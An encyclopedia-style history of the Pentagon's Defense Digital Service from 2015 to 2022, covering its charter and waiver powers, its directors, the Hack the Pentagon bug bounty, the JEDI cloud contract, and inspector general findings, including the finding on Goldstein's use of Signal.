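# The Pentagon's Defense Digital Service and Its Directors, 2015–2022

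## The office, its powers and its directors

The Defense Digital Service (DDS) was a small team of software engineers, designers and product managers inside the US Department of Defense (DoD). Defense Secretary Ash Carter set it up in November 2015 to bring people from commercial technology companies into the Pentagon for short periods to work on its worst software problems. Its members called it a "SWAT team of nerds". Chris Lynch, an entrepreneur from Seattle, founded it and led it until 2019. Brett Goldstein, a technologist and former Chicago police commander, succeeded him. Katie Olson, Goldstein's deputy, then ran it as acting director until the Pentagon merged it into a larger office in 2022.

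DDS was one of four bodies that the Pentagon merged to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads its work on data, analytics and AI. The Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), the memorandum that started the new office, gave its head the powers of all four, including the DDS director's unusual right to request exemptions from Pentagon rules. DDS also did some AI work. Vergun's *'SWAT team of nerds' tackles tough tech challenges* (2020) reports that Goldstein said in October 2020 that DDS was working with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's main AI body. Most of its projects, though, were software repair, security testing and cloud computing, and DDS seems to have mattered to military AI more for the staff and powers it brought to the merger than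 for any AI system it built.

### Origins

Carter modeled the Defense Digital Service on the United States Digital Service (USDS), which the White House had launched in August 2014 after the failure of the federal health-insurance website Healthcare.gov. Similar teams soon appeared in other departments, and FedScoop's *Pentagon's digital service team gets a leader* described them as spokes off a USDS hub. Carter announced a Pentagon branch in a lecture at Stanford in April 2015. By then, according to the Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation*, a first team was working in the Pentagon on transferring health records to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

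The records job is a fair example of the work the office was set up to do. In *Rebel with a cause*, an exit interview with Mehta (2019), Lynch called it one of the very first things he worked on. He said military doctors were scanning documents into a file format that Veterans Affairs would never support, unaware of the consequences. The system also relied, for what Lynch called "some strange acquisition requirement reason", on a product not designed as a database. The Department of Defense's May 2019 profile, *Defense Digital Service Delivers Mission-Aligned Tech for DOD*, instead attributes the problem to Veterans Affairs software that led to the denial of about 5% of health care requests. By the department's own figures, DDS engineers correctly processed 20,000 documents and cut the transfer time from three months to one day.

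Carter introduced Lynch as director on 18 November 2015, in a speech about personnel at George Washington University. It was Lynch's first day, and he had flown in from the West Coast the day before, according to Nextgov's *Meet the New Head of the Pentagon's Digital Service Team*. Carter presented DDS as part of Force of the Future, his programme to keep attracting talented people to the department, so DDS was from the start a recruiting scheme as much as a computing one. *Carter Details Force of the Future Initiatives* (Garamone, 2015) lists DDS beside internships, two-year posts for entrepreneurs and sabbaticals for service members.

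Lynch had been a development manager at Microsoft and then vice president of product engineering for seven years at Daptiv, a business software company. He also founded several start-ups, including North by Nine, a customer-experience platform that ConversIQ bought. He joined USDS about four years before VentureBeat interviewed him in 2019 for *Nerds and technologists must join AI race against China and Russia*, and worked there on benefits for service members.

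Augusta University (2019) credits Lynch with the idea for DDS. By its account, he pitched a "SWAT team of nerds" to Carter, expecting a cool reception, and Carter agreed to pay for it. But Carter announced the Pentagon branch seven months before Lynch became its director, so Lynch must either have made his pitch very soon after reaching Washington or have asked for something narrower, such as the separate charter and funding that few other agency teams had.

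### The charter

DDS first operated under memoranda from the Secretary. Carter issued a full charter, DoD Directive 5105.87, on 5 January 2017, about two weeks before he left office. The provisions below come from the Department of Defense's *Director, Defense Digital Service (DDS)* (2017), as amended in December 2019.

The Defense Digital Service's mission was to improve the department's digital services, a term that covers code, data, applications and technical advice, through "hands-on" work on specific projects. The Secretary chose the director, who reported directly to the Secretary's immediate office and to the Deputy Secretary. Few teams of its size reported so directly to the top of the department, which had nearly three million people by the count in the service's *The rebels won*. Goldstein considered this direct access a big advantage because the team could respond quickly to technical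 problems. Washington Headquarters Services, which handles administration for many Pentagon offices, managed personnel, money and contracting support.

The director also had a right of access. Every part of the department, from the military services to the combatant commands, had to open its information and computer systems to DDS "as determined by the Director", within the limits of security rules and statute. This included contracts and technical documents as well as code, because a purchasing decision could cause a software fault, as the health records showed. The right applied only to DDS projects.

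The director also chose those projects, after consulting the offices concerned and in coordination with the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. The standard was "project impact", meaning fit with the department's priorities, wide usefulness, and gains in cost, speed or performance. Once the director had chosen a project, the heads of the affected organisations had to ensure that it went ahead without delay, as far as the law allowed.

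DDS's powers were limited. It had to make its purchases through a military department or another federal body, and its charter did not change the duties of the Pentagon's other senior officials. Its part in JEDI, the planned $10 billion cloud contract, also depended on working with other offices.

### The waiver procedure

The director could also ask for a policy waiver, meaning permission to set aside a Pentagon rule that stood in the way of DDS's work. The procedure ran as follows:

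1. The director sends the request to the office that issued the rule.
2. That office must decide within four business days of receiving it.
3. If the office agrees, DDS may proceed without following the rule.
4. If the office refuses, it must document its reasons in full and promptly send them to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, who makes the decision.

An office that refuses a waiver request has less than a week to do so and must defend its refusal in writing to the department's leaders. No provision of the directive treats a missed deadline as consent. The procedure covers only the department's own regulations, directives, instructions and other policies, not statutes. The director can only request a waiver, and someone else must approve it. Two directors nevertheless signed waivers for themselves, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Digital Service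 Support of DoD Programs and Operations* (2024).

A waiver also leaves the rule in place for everybody else. The director could recommend policy changes but could not make them. Lynch seems to have found this awkward. He told Mehta that he sometimes wondered how anyone got small things done without the "super powers" DDS had acquired, and that his team got to do a lot of things that others in the department did not.

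### The amendment of December 2019

Deputy Secretary David Norquist approved a revised charter on 4 December 2019. Its most practical effect was on hiring. Until then DDS had recruited through USDS, which could also lend it employees. The revised charter dropped the duty to consult the USDS Administrator and moved recruitment to Washington Headquarters Services, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2021). Goldstein told investigators that he and his staff had worried about diversity and possible discrimination in the USDS arrangements, and wanted to run their own hiring.

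The revision also required the Defense Information Systems Agency, which supplies much of the department's computing, to provide services when the DDS director requested them. The agency also had to consult the director on adapting its policies to modern software methods such as DevSecOps, in which teams build, secure and run software as one continuous and largely automated process.

Norquist also changed how refused requests were handled. The amendment's summary does not give the earlier wording, so the exact procedure described above is certain only from December 2019. But the DoD Office of Inspector General treated the basic duty to ask the office that issued the rule as binding on waivers going back to 2017.

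### Staff and projects

Lynch called a job at DDS a "tour of duty for nerds". In the Department of Defense's *Defense Digital Service Emphasizes Results for Service Members* (2018), he described tours of one or two years and said he wanted engineers who had "built and shipped products", along with designers and product managers. Other accounts give two years, or two to four. The auditors' description explains most of the difference. DDS hired people on two-year contracts that it could extend once, for another two years, after which they went back to the private sector. Goldstein saw "some beauty to that model", since people arrive keen and know their time is limited. But DDS also lost knowledge when people left, and auditors later found that project managers had gone without leaving adequate records of their work.

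The office had roughly 70 technologists in May 2019, 19 of them active-duty service members, and 82 staff in October 2020. We're In!'s *Defense Digital Service Acting Director Katie Olson on drones* gives a staff of about 80 under Olson. Staff worked from the Pentagon; Augusta, Georgia; and Mountain View, California. One employee worked in the US embassy in Paris.

DDS called each piece of work an engagement and listed 92 between November 2015 and July 2021, in fields including AI, GPS, military pay and insider threats. Staff compiled the list by hand. Before drawing their sample, the auditors set aside four entries, one of them a duplicate, and sorted the other 88 by type.

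| Type of engagement | What DDS did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Built technology and handed it to the host organisation, usually over six months to a year | 37 |
| Discovery sprint | Sent four to six people for up to a month to study an organisation's problems and write a report | 24 |
| Rapid response | Answered an urgent technical problem with a quick fix or a report on ways forward | 21 |
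| Tech navigator | Lent experts as advisers, for instance during a complex purchase | 6 |

DDS also grouped related engagements into long-running portfolios, which the auditors did not count separately. The auditors described projects as the majority of the work, but by their own numbers projects were about two in five engagements. Of the 88 engagements, 49 came under a single priority, the security of the department's systems and other assets.

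Work normally began with a request from elsewhere in the department, though DDS could start cybersecurity engagements itself. A proposal had to address a critical gap that endangered lives and offer radical change in the systems and processes that protect troops, secure the department's assets and keep it ahead of adversaries. DDS also had to have people with the right skills. Proposals that met these tests then had to fit one of four priorities: protecting forces, securing systems, responding to urgent problems, or countering technically advanced rivals.

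These tests are much stricter than the charter's "project impact", which could include cost savings. They are also hard to reconcile with some of DDS's projects. Under Lynch, it worked on the system that arranges household moves for some 450,000 military families a year, where problems are a real nuisance but rarely endanger lives. Either the tests became stricter later or the office applied them loosely. Goldstein told the Department of Defense in 2019 that his criteria were potential impact, sustainability and long-term ownership within the department, which put more emphasis on who would maintain the software after DDS left.

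### The directors and their dates

- Chris Lynch, director, 18 November 2015 to May 2019. He came from Seattle start-ups by way of USDS, and left to found a defence contracting firm.
- Brett Goldstein, director, 24 June 2019 to 2021, most probably June. He started in technology at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, joined the Chicago police after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later became the city's chief data officer and then its chief information officer.
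- Katie Olson, acting director, from Goldstein's departure in 2021 until the merger of 2022. She joined DDS in 2019 as chief of staff and became deputy director in 2020, according to ExecutiveGov's *Katie Olson to Temporarily Succeed Brett Goldstein as Defense Digital Service Director* (2021).

Goldstein had worked with data in government for years before he came to the Pentagon. He built and commanded the Chicago police's Predictive Analytics Group, according to Code for America's *Brett Goldstein*, and the Pearson Institute describes him as the country's first municipal chief data officer. The Navy took him on as an outside expert in October 2017, and he started at DDS in November 2018.

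The department announced his appointment as director on 23 April 2019, and a DDS spokesperson told Federal Times, in a report Defense News also carried, that he would start that week. A department profile called him director in May. The DoD Office of Inspector General, whose investigators reviewed his personnel documents, says he assumed the post on 24 June. The June date is preferable, and the earlier reports probably reflect a handover already under way.

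Goldstein probably left in June 2021, though the date of his departure is harder to establish. FedScoop's *Brett Goldstein to step down as Defense Digital Service director in June*, from May 2021, said that he would leave the next month and then advise the department as a consultant. The inspector general's report of 21 June 2021 still calls him director. In the 2024 audit, the auditors could not review a former director's emails "between January 2020 and November 2021", which might suggest that he stayed until the autumn. But he must have left by early September, because the department kept the emails for only 120 days after his departure and the auditors learned on 3 January 2022 that they were gone.

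Olson signed *And just like that…2021 comes to a close* (Olson, 2021), a letter to staff and their families, as Acting Director. She still held that title in early 2022, when GovConWire reported her move to a new post as the CDAO's deputy for digital services. By then DDS no longer reported directly to the Secretary. Since 1 February 2022, it had reported through the head of the CDAO.

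## Chris Lynch: Hack the Pentagon and the JEDI cloud contract

Lynch treated Hack the Pentagon, a $150,000 test of five websites, as training for JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. "You can't start with JEDI at an organization like this," he told Breaking Defense as he prepared to leave in 2019. He said his team first had to learn how to do "a very small simple acquisition". When Mehta asked what he was proudest of, he began with the same two projects, then decided he had no favourite.

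### The bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outside researchers for the security flaws they find and report. Companies such as Facebook and Twitter already ran them, but no federal agency had tried one. One obstacle was that anyone who probes a military website without permission risks prosecution. Hack the Pentagon gave participants the department's consent to use certain hacking techniques on certain sites for a fixed period.

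DDS won approval for the scheme in January 2016 and in March hired HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for businesses, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. Hackers registered through HackerOne and had to pass background checks, as Lemos (2016) reported in *Pentagon Bug Bounty Contest Uncovers at Least 100 Vulnerabilities*. Using a company as an intermediary also reassured people who suspected the Pentagon of building a database of hackers.

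Testing ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016. It covered defense.gov and four other public sites and excluded all of the Department of Defense's critical networks. Participants reported flaws to HackerOne, which removed duplicates and false alarms. The Defense Media Activity, the department's media organisation, worked with DDS and existing contractors to fix the genuine flaws almost as fast as the reports came in. DDS held daily calls with the offices concerned and had a plan for stopping anyone who went beyond the permitted sites.

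The first report arrived after 13 minutes. The Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) lists 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid flaws that nobody else had reported. The pilot cost $150,000, or a little under $1,100 per flaw, including HackerOne's share. About half of the total went to the hackers.

The department itself estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit, but the $150,000 figure excludes the time of the government staff who ran the program and settled its legal questions. The department's earlier penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, had missed all 138 flaws, which is a better argument for the method than the estimated savings.

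### What followed the pilot

In June 2016 the Pentagon announced three further steps: a standing policy for reporting flaws without fear of prosecution, bug bounties in other parts of the department, and incentives for contractors to open their own systems to testing.

The reporting policy has had the widest reach. The Vulnerability Disclosure Program, which the DoD Cyber Crime Center runs, opened in November 2016 and takes reports all year. In its first five years it received more than 36,000 reports from over 3,000 researchers in 45 countries, and analysts judged nearly 70% of the reports worth acting on, according to the center's *DoD Vulnerability Program Reaches Five-Year Milestone*. The center processed its 50,000th report in March 2024, and by then the department had resolved more than 27,000 flaws, according to SC Media's *Vulnerability reports to DoD reach 50K*.

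The bug bounties spread too. By May 2019 the Army, the Air Force and others had run their own, hackers had reported over 5,000 verified flaws, and crowdsourcing firms had won contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Cyber Security News' *Pentagon Received 50,000+ Vulnerability Reports Since November 2016* puts the number of bounties at more than 40. Few pilots of this size have become permanent programmes so quickly, so Lynch's pride in this project seems justified.

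### What JEDI was to buy

Cloud computing means renting storage, processing power and software tools over a network instead of owning the machines. In December 2014 the Pentagon let its organisations buy cloud services directly, and by May 2018 they had more than 500 cloud efforts, each with its own contract and security arrangements. Defense Secretary James Mattis worried that the department's systems were unevenly secured and could not share information, and he told his deputy, Patrick Shanahan, to solve the problem. The fullest account of what followed is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020).

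JEDI was to supply general-purpose computing and storage, and platforms for running the department's own applications, at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels. It had to reach from data centers in the United States to the "tactical edge", meaning forces with poor connections, such as aircraft carriers and foot patrols. The Pentagon planned to put small JEDI servers on ships, in vehicles and in backpacks.

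The contract would set terms and prices in a catalog, from which military organisations would order what they needed. Spending was capped at $10 billion over ten years, and the supplier was guaranteed only $1 million. Its prices could not exceed those it charged the public, and had to fall when those fell. The supplier could also add new services to the catalog later. This provision was sensible in a fast-changing market, but it became the contract's main legal weakness.

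### The part DDS played

On 13 September 2017 Shanahan told Lynch to use "a tailored acquisition process" to obtain a modern cloud for the whole department. Lynch began forming a team the same day. Over the next four months, DDS held eight meetings with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, and asked each company the same eight questions. The Pentagon's head of cost assessment said Shanahan made the key decisions in small meetings. Lynch, his deputy and the DDS general counsel typically attended them.

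In January 2018 Shanahan moved the purchase from DDS to a new program office and made Lynch an adviser to it. In June he put the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, in charge of the whole effort. DDS kept some influence because its general counsel became the program manager that October. But a separate team evaluated the bids, and Lynch had left by the time it chose a winner. Nix's headline, *Pentagon's designer of $10 billion JEDI cloud is stepping down*, is fair if "designer" refers to the early planning.

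### Why one supplier

The program office compared five ways of meeting the department's needs against eight objectives. A cloud mainly from one JEDI supplier met seven of them, and a cloud from several suppliers met three. The contracting officer, who was legally responsible for the purchase, then had to justify a single award, because federal rules favor several. She gave three reasons:

- **Price.** The supplier would have to invest heavily in classified systems and field equipment, and would charge less if it could expect all the orders.
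- **Administration.** With several suppliers, each order would need its own competition, which could take up to a year. She put the cost at $127,851.84 per order, against $2,595.71 with one supplier.
- **Security and data.** Staff would have to connect the different companies' clouds by hand, which invites mistakes, and scattered data would be harder to use for analysis and AI.

She estimated that a single award would save over $500 million in administrative costs over ten years, assuming 4,032 orders a year. But at her prices, 4,032 orders would save about $505 million in total, so either the ten-year saving should be ten times larger or the order count covers the whole decade. She gave investigators no supporting documents, which the rules did not require her to keep, and said the estimates came from her team's professional experience.

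DDS argued more persuasively from the example of the CIA, which had bought its cloud from a single company in 2013. A DDS official told investigators that the CIA had then lacked the skills to connect and secure several clouds, and that the Pentagon's workforce was now in the same position. By March 2019 the CIA felt ready to use several suppliers and announced that it would do so in its next contract. On this view, JEDI was a first stage from which the Pentagon would learn. The department also never planned to put everything in JEDI. The favored option moved 80% of applications there and left the rest in data centers or with at least one other cloud company.

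Investigators could not establish who had decided on a single award. Shanahan said he favored one but did not recall making the final choice. The head of cost assessment said Shanahan had made it, while the contracting officer said it was Ellen Lord, the under secretary for acquisition. Lord remembered only that the question was still open in January 2018.

### The objections and Lynch's replies

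In August 2018, Oracle protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal contracts. Oracle argued that a single award of this size was unlawful and that the requirements shut out competitors. It also warned that the Pentagon would be "locked into legacy cloud for a decade or more", according to FedScoop's *Oracle's JEDI cloud contract protest denied*. IBM protested in October, adding that the Pentagon had done too little market research and had not defined the work well enough to fix prices for it. Fortune (2018) reported that Google, which also wanted the contract split, withdrew its bid.

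Much of the anger concerned seven pass-or-fail requirements, which the Pentagon called gates. One required bidders to have at least three U.S. data centers already running services with federal security approval. Another required bidders to be large enough that JEDI would not account for most of their cloud usage. Representatives Steven Womack and Tom Cole asked the inspector general to investigate, because the gates seemed to favor one contractor and senior officials reportedly had "significant connections" to Amazon, which already held the CIA's cloud contract.

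"I would never have changed a single thing about how we did JEDI," Lynch told Breaking Defense, adding that DDS should not make decisions out of fear of a backlash. He described JEDI as a platform for running national defense across the world with nearly unlimited computing and storage, and said it was "not about commercial cloud". The Pentagon lacked such a platform, he said, with "dire consequences". He attributed any upset over JEDI to its importance.

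Most of Lynch's replies in the interview defend the Pentagon's need for a cloud, which few critics had questioned. Oracle and IBM wanted to sell it one and hardly disputed the need. They objected to having a single supplier for up to ten years, which Lynch's replies do not address. The department did respond to that objection, arguing that under existing law several awards would slow the delivery of new tools to troops.

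### What the courts decided about the design

In *Oracle America, Inc.* (2018), GAO rejected all of Oracle's arguments. It then dismissed IBM's protest because Oracle had raised much the same points in the Court of Federal Claims.

That court decided for the Pentagon in July 2019 and accepted the contracting officer's three reasons, but it found a fault in Lord's certification. For a contract above $112 million, the law also required a senior official to certify that one of four exceptions applied. Lord had chosen the exception for contracts that set fixed prices for specific tasks. The court held that JEDI did not qualify, because the contract could not already include prices for services that the supplier would add years later.

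Oracle still lost, because it had admitted that it could not pass one of the gates and so would also have been excluded from a multiple-award competition. In September 2020 an appeals court agreed that any errors had not harmed the company, Fortune (2020) reported. Oracle objected in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021) that the judges had found a breach of federal law and then excused it as harmless. In October 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Oracle America Inc. v. United States* (2021).

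In April 2020 the inspector general disagreed with the court and called Lord's certification lawful, but the court's reading of the statute should carry more weight. Oracle's defeat therefore shows only that it was not the right company to bring the complaint, not that the Pentagon had followed the law.

### The DDS employee who went to Amazon

The most damaging allegations concerned Deap Ubhi, a DDS product manager who had worked for Amazon's cloud business until January 2016. Lynch put him on the cloud team in September 2017. The DoD Office of Inspector General established the following sequence:

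1. Between April and August 2017 Ubhi discussed a job in Amazon's cloud business, then withdrew. He told nobody at DDS.
2. On 22 September, nine days after joining the cloud team, he contacted his former Amazon supervisor about another post.
3. On 3 October he gave the supervisor a verbal commitment to return. He prepared a draft statement of the problem that the Pentagon's cloud should solve on the same day.
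4. Later that month he sat in on DDS's meetings with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and on 27 October he accepted Amazon's offer.
5. On 31 October he withdrew from the project, saying that Amazon wanted to buy his start-up, Tablehero. Amazon had turned down a Tablehero deal in December 2016 and later told the Pentagon that it had never offered to buy the company.

Ubhi broke federal contracting and ethics rules by hiding the negotiations and working on JEDI during them, and he lied three times to Amazon and Pentagon officials. He refused, on his lawyer's advice, to speak to investigators. Federal prosecutors declined to charge him and gave no reasons.

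The contracting officer, the Court of Federal Claims and the inspector general all concluded that he had not affected the contract. He worked on JEDI for only seven weeks, before there were any formal requirements, and the award went to Amazon's rival two years later.

The inspector general called Ubhi's contribution "minimal," which slightly understates it. Lynch said he had asked Ubhi to draft the strategy document and the business case, and Ubhi attended meetings where senior officials debated whether to use one supplier or several. No witness could remember what he said there. But Lord was still undecided two months after Ubhi left, so it is unlikely that he had settled the question.

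DDS had taken some precautions. Its general counsel briefed Ubhi on ethics, referred an earlier possible conflict to the department's ethics lawyers, and asked about his financial interests before he joined the cloud team. These checks depended on his honesty and had at least one gap. Ubhi was responsible for collecting the team's non-disclosure agreements, and he handed in his own unsigned.

The inspector general found one other ethics breach. Stacy Cummings, an acquisition official outside DDS, took part in JEDI meetings while owning Microsoft shares. Her breach did not affect the award either. Investigators cleared Mattis and the other former officials whom Oracle had accused.

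### From award to cancellation

Seven companies had bid, and by April 2019 only Amazon and Microsoft remained. The Pentagon chose Microsoft on 25 October 2019. Within an hour, the department mistakenly emailed Amazon 13 confidential reports on Microsoft's bid.

Amazon sued, alleging serious errors in the evaluation and pressure from President Trump, a frequent critic of its founder, Jeff Bezos. The officials who scored the bids told the inspector general they felt no such pressure, and most were unknown to the White House. But Pentagon lawyers, citing presidential privilege, stopped several senior witnesses from answering questions about their contacts with the White House. The inspector general therefore could not rule out interference by more senior officials. Breaking Defense pointed out that the finding about the evaluators apparently rested on their own testimony.

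In February 2020 the Court of Federal Claims halted work on JEDI. The judge thought Amazon would likely prove that the Pentagon had misjudged part of Microsoft's proposal in one pricing scenario. The order did not depend on the claims about Trump. The case was still unresolved in July 2021, when the Pentagon cancelled the contract. It said that its needs and the cloud market had changed, and announced that it would use several suppliers instead.

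### The replacement

In December 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract, which has a ceiling of $9 billion, DefenseScoop reported. The four companies compete for individual orders under the contract. Oracle, which could not meet JEDI's gate criteria, now sells to the Pentagon alongside the two JEDI finalists, Amazon and Microsoft.

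Officials told MeriTalk that the department had placed more than $3.9 billion in orders, but Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) cites contract data showing only $1 billion obligated, meaning legally committed. The larger number probably includes the full value of orders that the department will pay for over several years.

In September 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency invited bids, due by 6 October, for a successor contract with the largest cloud companies, worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years. The agency expects to invite bids in early 2027 for a companion contract open to smaller and more specialized suppliers.

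### Lynch's claims against the outcome

Lynch was right that the Pentagon needed this kind of cloud service. Much as JEDI was meant to, JWCC provides equipment for troops in the field and services at all three classification levels. The Pentagon now wants to more than double the contract's spending limit.

The case for a single supplier has fared worse. The contracting officer had feared that competing a single order could take a year. Under JWCC the process takes 45 business days on average, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026). The department has placed just over 200 orders in more than three years, so the administrative burden is also far smaller than she assumed. Speed was a main reason for choosing one supplier, but the department waited more than five years from Shanahan's order for a working contract. Using several suppliers might still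 have gone badly in 2018, when the Pentagon and the cloud companies had less experience than they did by 2022.

JEDI's designers seem to have judged the market well. Although JWCC is open to four companies, Amazon and Microsoft, the final two bidders for JEDI, have so far received 83% of the money committed under it. Oracle and Google have shared the rest.

Lynch's claim that he "would never have changed a single thing" is much harder to defend. He made it before the court faulted Lord's certification, but after Amazon had told the Pentagon that Ubhi might have lied about why he withdrew. Basing the single award on a different legal exception, or asking Amazon in 2017 to confirm Ubhi's explanation, would have given opponents fewer grounds for attack without making JEDI less ambitious.

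The Hack the Pentagon bug bounty showed that DDS could quickly bring a commercial practice into the department with a small contract and a willing partner. But it was poor preparation for JEDI in one important respect. No large company stood to lose billions of dollars if HackerOne won, while JEDI's losing bidders had the money and the legal right to keep fighting.

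## Brett Goldstein's tenure and the inspector general's findings

Acting Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan picked Brett Goldstein to succeed Lynch, Breaking Defense reported. When the DoD Office of Inspector General looked into complaints against Goldstein, he told investigators that the Secretary and Deputy Secretary had told him to focus DDS on increasing "lethality", the military's ability to kill enemies and destroy targets. Most public information about how he ran the office comes from the inspector general's report, so it covers his disputed decisions far better than his routine ones.

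### New priorities and tighter management

Goldstein halted several projects begun under Lynch because he thought they were not part of DDS's mission and did not want to spend more money on them. The investigators' report does not name the projects. Goldstein also began to enforce an existing "80/20 rule", under which employees gave 80% of their time to their main project and 20% to secondary tasks. He was puzzled to learn that some people came to work without a project.

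Goldstein also said that attendance records did not match what employees were reporting, and he suspected that some used sick leave as vacation before leaving DDS. He asked personnel specialists to overhaul the timekeeping process. One subordinate said he also limited overseas trips to the people who were needed, which annoyed colleagues who saw travel as a perk.

Goldstein called some of these decisions "exceptionally unpopular" and said that morale, including his own, was low while employees were leaving. He argued that a growing office needed formal processes. Lynch had told Breaking Defense that he deliberately chose never to worry about the organisation's longevity, and people who had joined an office run that way were likely to resent the new rules.

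The shift toward combat forces was probably less abrupt than it felt to long-serving staff. Lynch said DDS had worked mostly on business systems "in the beginning", but by 2019 its engineers had written code in Afghanistan and Iraq. Two of the projects under Goldstein that were most useful to troops had started before he took over.

### Counter-drone work and Jyn

Under Lynch, DDS fielded an electronic jammer that protected combat troops from drones, and Goldstein continued the counter-drone work. In October 2020 he said a rapid response team was on standby to fly to remote areas if small, hard-to-detect drones became a threat there, Vergun reported. DDS staff also helped guard the hospital ships Comfort and Mercy against drone attack while the ships supported the COVID-19 response. All of this work was defensive, so Goldstein seems to have understood "lethality" broadly, as support for forces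 in the field.

Some of the people on the counter-drone project came through Jyn, a program that used a commercial hiring website to recruit technically skilled service members for pilot projects. It was named after the heroine of the Star Wars film *Rogue One*. Lynch said the armed forces had talented software engineers who were waiting for security clearances, lacked modern coding tools, or held jobs that didn't use their skills. One new Navy ensign was "waiting on their clearance and counting push-ups" until DDS put them on the counter-drone project.

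DDS launched Jyn with Army Cyber Command, which then set up a center called Tatooine at Fort Gordon, Georgia. The program later spread to the other services. Lieutenant Colonel Natalie Vanatta of the Army Cyber Institute called DDS and its offshoots "a tremendous game changer" for bringing in outside expertise, but she wanted the military to build the approach into its whole workforce instead of keeping it separate. Her criticism is fair, because a small program can help a few engineers without changing the personnel system that put them in the wrong jobs.

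During the pandemic, DDS and medical staff developed a COVID-19 symptom checker that military personnel and their families could use to decide whether they needed care. DDS also worked with the National Security Agency to protect Operation Warp Speed, the government's vaccine program, from cyberattack.

### The internet-address pilot

Goldstein's most puzzling project involved about 174 million internet addresses that the Pentagon owned but was not using. They made up about 4% of all addresses in version 4 of the Internet Protocol, which has been in use since 1983 and allows only about 4.3 billion.

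Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to. If nobody announces a block of addresses, an outsider can announce it and use the addresses without permission, which is called squatting. SecurityWeek reported that the Pentagon had a recurring problem with squatters, partly because new addresses of this type had been scarce since 2011. By announcing its addresses itself or through a contractor, the department could receive their traffic and see who was using them.

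DDS chose Global Resource Systems as the contractor. Goldstein said the pilot would "assess, evaluate and prevent unauthorized use" of the Pentagon's address space and might also identify vulnerabilities. Foreign hackers sometimes work from unused address blocks, so watching the traffic could help the department spot intrusions.

Outsiders noticed the change long before the Pentagon explained it. Global Resource Systems, a little-known Florida company, first announced the addresses minutes before President Trump left office in January 2021, according to the Benton Institute's *Minutes before Trump left office, millions of the Pentagon's dormant IP addresses*. The company was only months old and had no publicly reported federal contracts and no obvious public website. The Pentagon declined to say why it had used the company instead of announcing the addresses itself, which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette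 called "a far more routine approach".

The Pentagon explained the timing in a statement quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2021), saying that DDS had planned the pilot in autumn 2020 and launched it in mid-January, once the infrastructure was ready. It also wanted to keep the pilot inconspicuous so it could observe the traffic as it was. This is plausible, since squatters who knew about the test might have moved elsewhere. The department took back control of the addresses in September 2021, according to LittleSis' *Global Resource Systems LLC*.

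Congress asked whether Goldstein's office had the authority to transfer the addresses. In July 2022 the DoD Office of Inspector General replied in a classified letter that the former director had not violated department policy, because the DDS charter gave him broad authority to start projects to look for cybersecurity weaknesses. The letter's public summary covers only his authority, not why DDS chose that company or what the pilot found.

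### The 2021 investigation

Between 22 March and 18 June 2020, the department's hotline received 30 complaints against Goldstein, most of them anonymous. The complaints generally alleged that he had created a negative work environment by failing to treat subordinates with dignity and respect. Investigators interviewed 38 witnesses, including Goldstein, and reviewed more than 26,000 emails and other electronic messages. They judged each allegation by the preponderance of the evidence, meaning whether it was more likely true than not.

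The head of USDS, the White House technology team, had already asked Goldstein to resign in August 2019, after several DDS employees alleged that he bullied staff and treated women differently from men. The USDS head told investigators he knew of no incident that was "clearly offensive or sexist", but believed women were not valued or heard as much as others. Goldstein did not resign, and he strongly denied the allegation.

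Investigators interviewed 16 of the women who worked for Goldstein, and 13 said he did not treat women differently. Two of the others described incidents they had experienced themselves. The third relied on a colleague's account of being screamed at, but the colleague told investigators it had not happened. Investigators also traced employees he had supposedly yelled or sworn at, and those employees denied it.

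Eighteen subordinates praised Goldstein's leadership, and some called him "inspiring" or "measured". Others described him as authoritarian, very cutting, or the worst leader they had known. The inspector general did not substantiate the allegation of mistreatment, concluding that the behavior was not misconduct but that Goldstein's supervisor could consider it as a performance matter.

A DDS spokesperson said the report showed "there was no evidence for the allegations", according to Defense One's *Defense Digital Service Director Violated Policy by Using Signal App, IG Says*. This is an overstatement, because some witnesses did support the complaints. Investigators weighed their evidence against the rest and found it insufficient. The spokesperson did not comment on the part of the report that went against Goldstein.

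### Signal

That part concerned Signal, a commercial app for encrypted messages and calls, which the Pentagon had not authorized for official business. Investigators came across the evidence in Goldstein's emails and messages, though none of the original allegations had led them to look for it. Some of these emails and messages gave subordinates his Signal number and encouraged them to use it. DDS already had permission to use Slack, another commercial messaging service.

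Eleven subordinates said they had used Signal to discuss official information with Goldstein and other colleagues, generally because they thought it was safer than their government phones. Five of the eleven said they had the impression that people at DDS used it for classified or sensitive matters. Four said they had the impression that its purpose was to avoid records rules and the Freedom of Information Act. The inspector general did not conclude that Goldstein had sent classified information or set out to hide records.

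Goldstein said he considered ordinary calls and text messages unsafe and Signal a secure way to discuss unclassified information. He acknowledged that the app was unauthorized but said he was working with DDS's general counsel and the office of the department's chief information officer to get it approved for some parts of the Pentagon. An email from March 2020 confirms that officials were discussing this, but investigators found no approval.

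Goldstein's security argument had some merit, but it did not address the department's other concern, record keeping, because Signal users can delete their message history. Pentagon rules allowed staff to use an unofficial account for official business only in an emergency or for another critical need when official channels would not work, and required them to copy the message to an official account within 20 days. On 18 March 2020, the chief information officer's chief of staff also sent senior officials, including Goldstein, guidance not to share department information on any outside messaging app.

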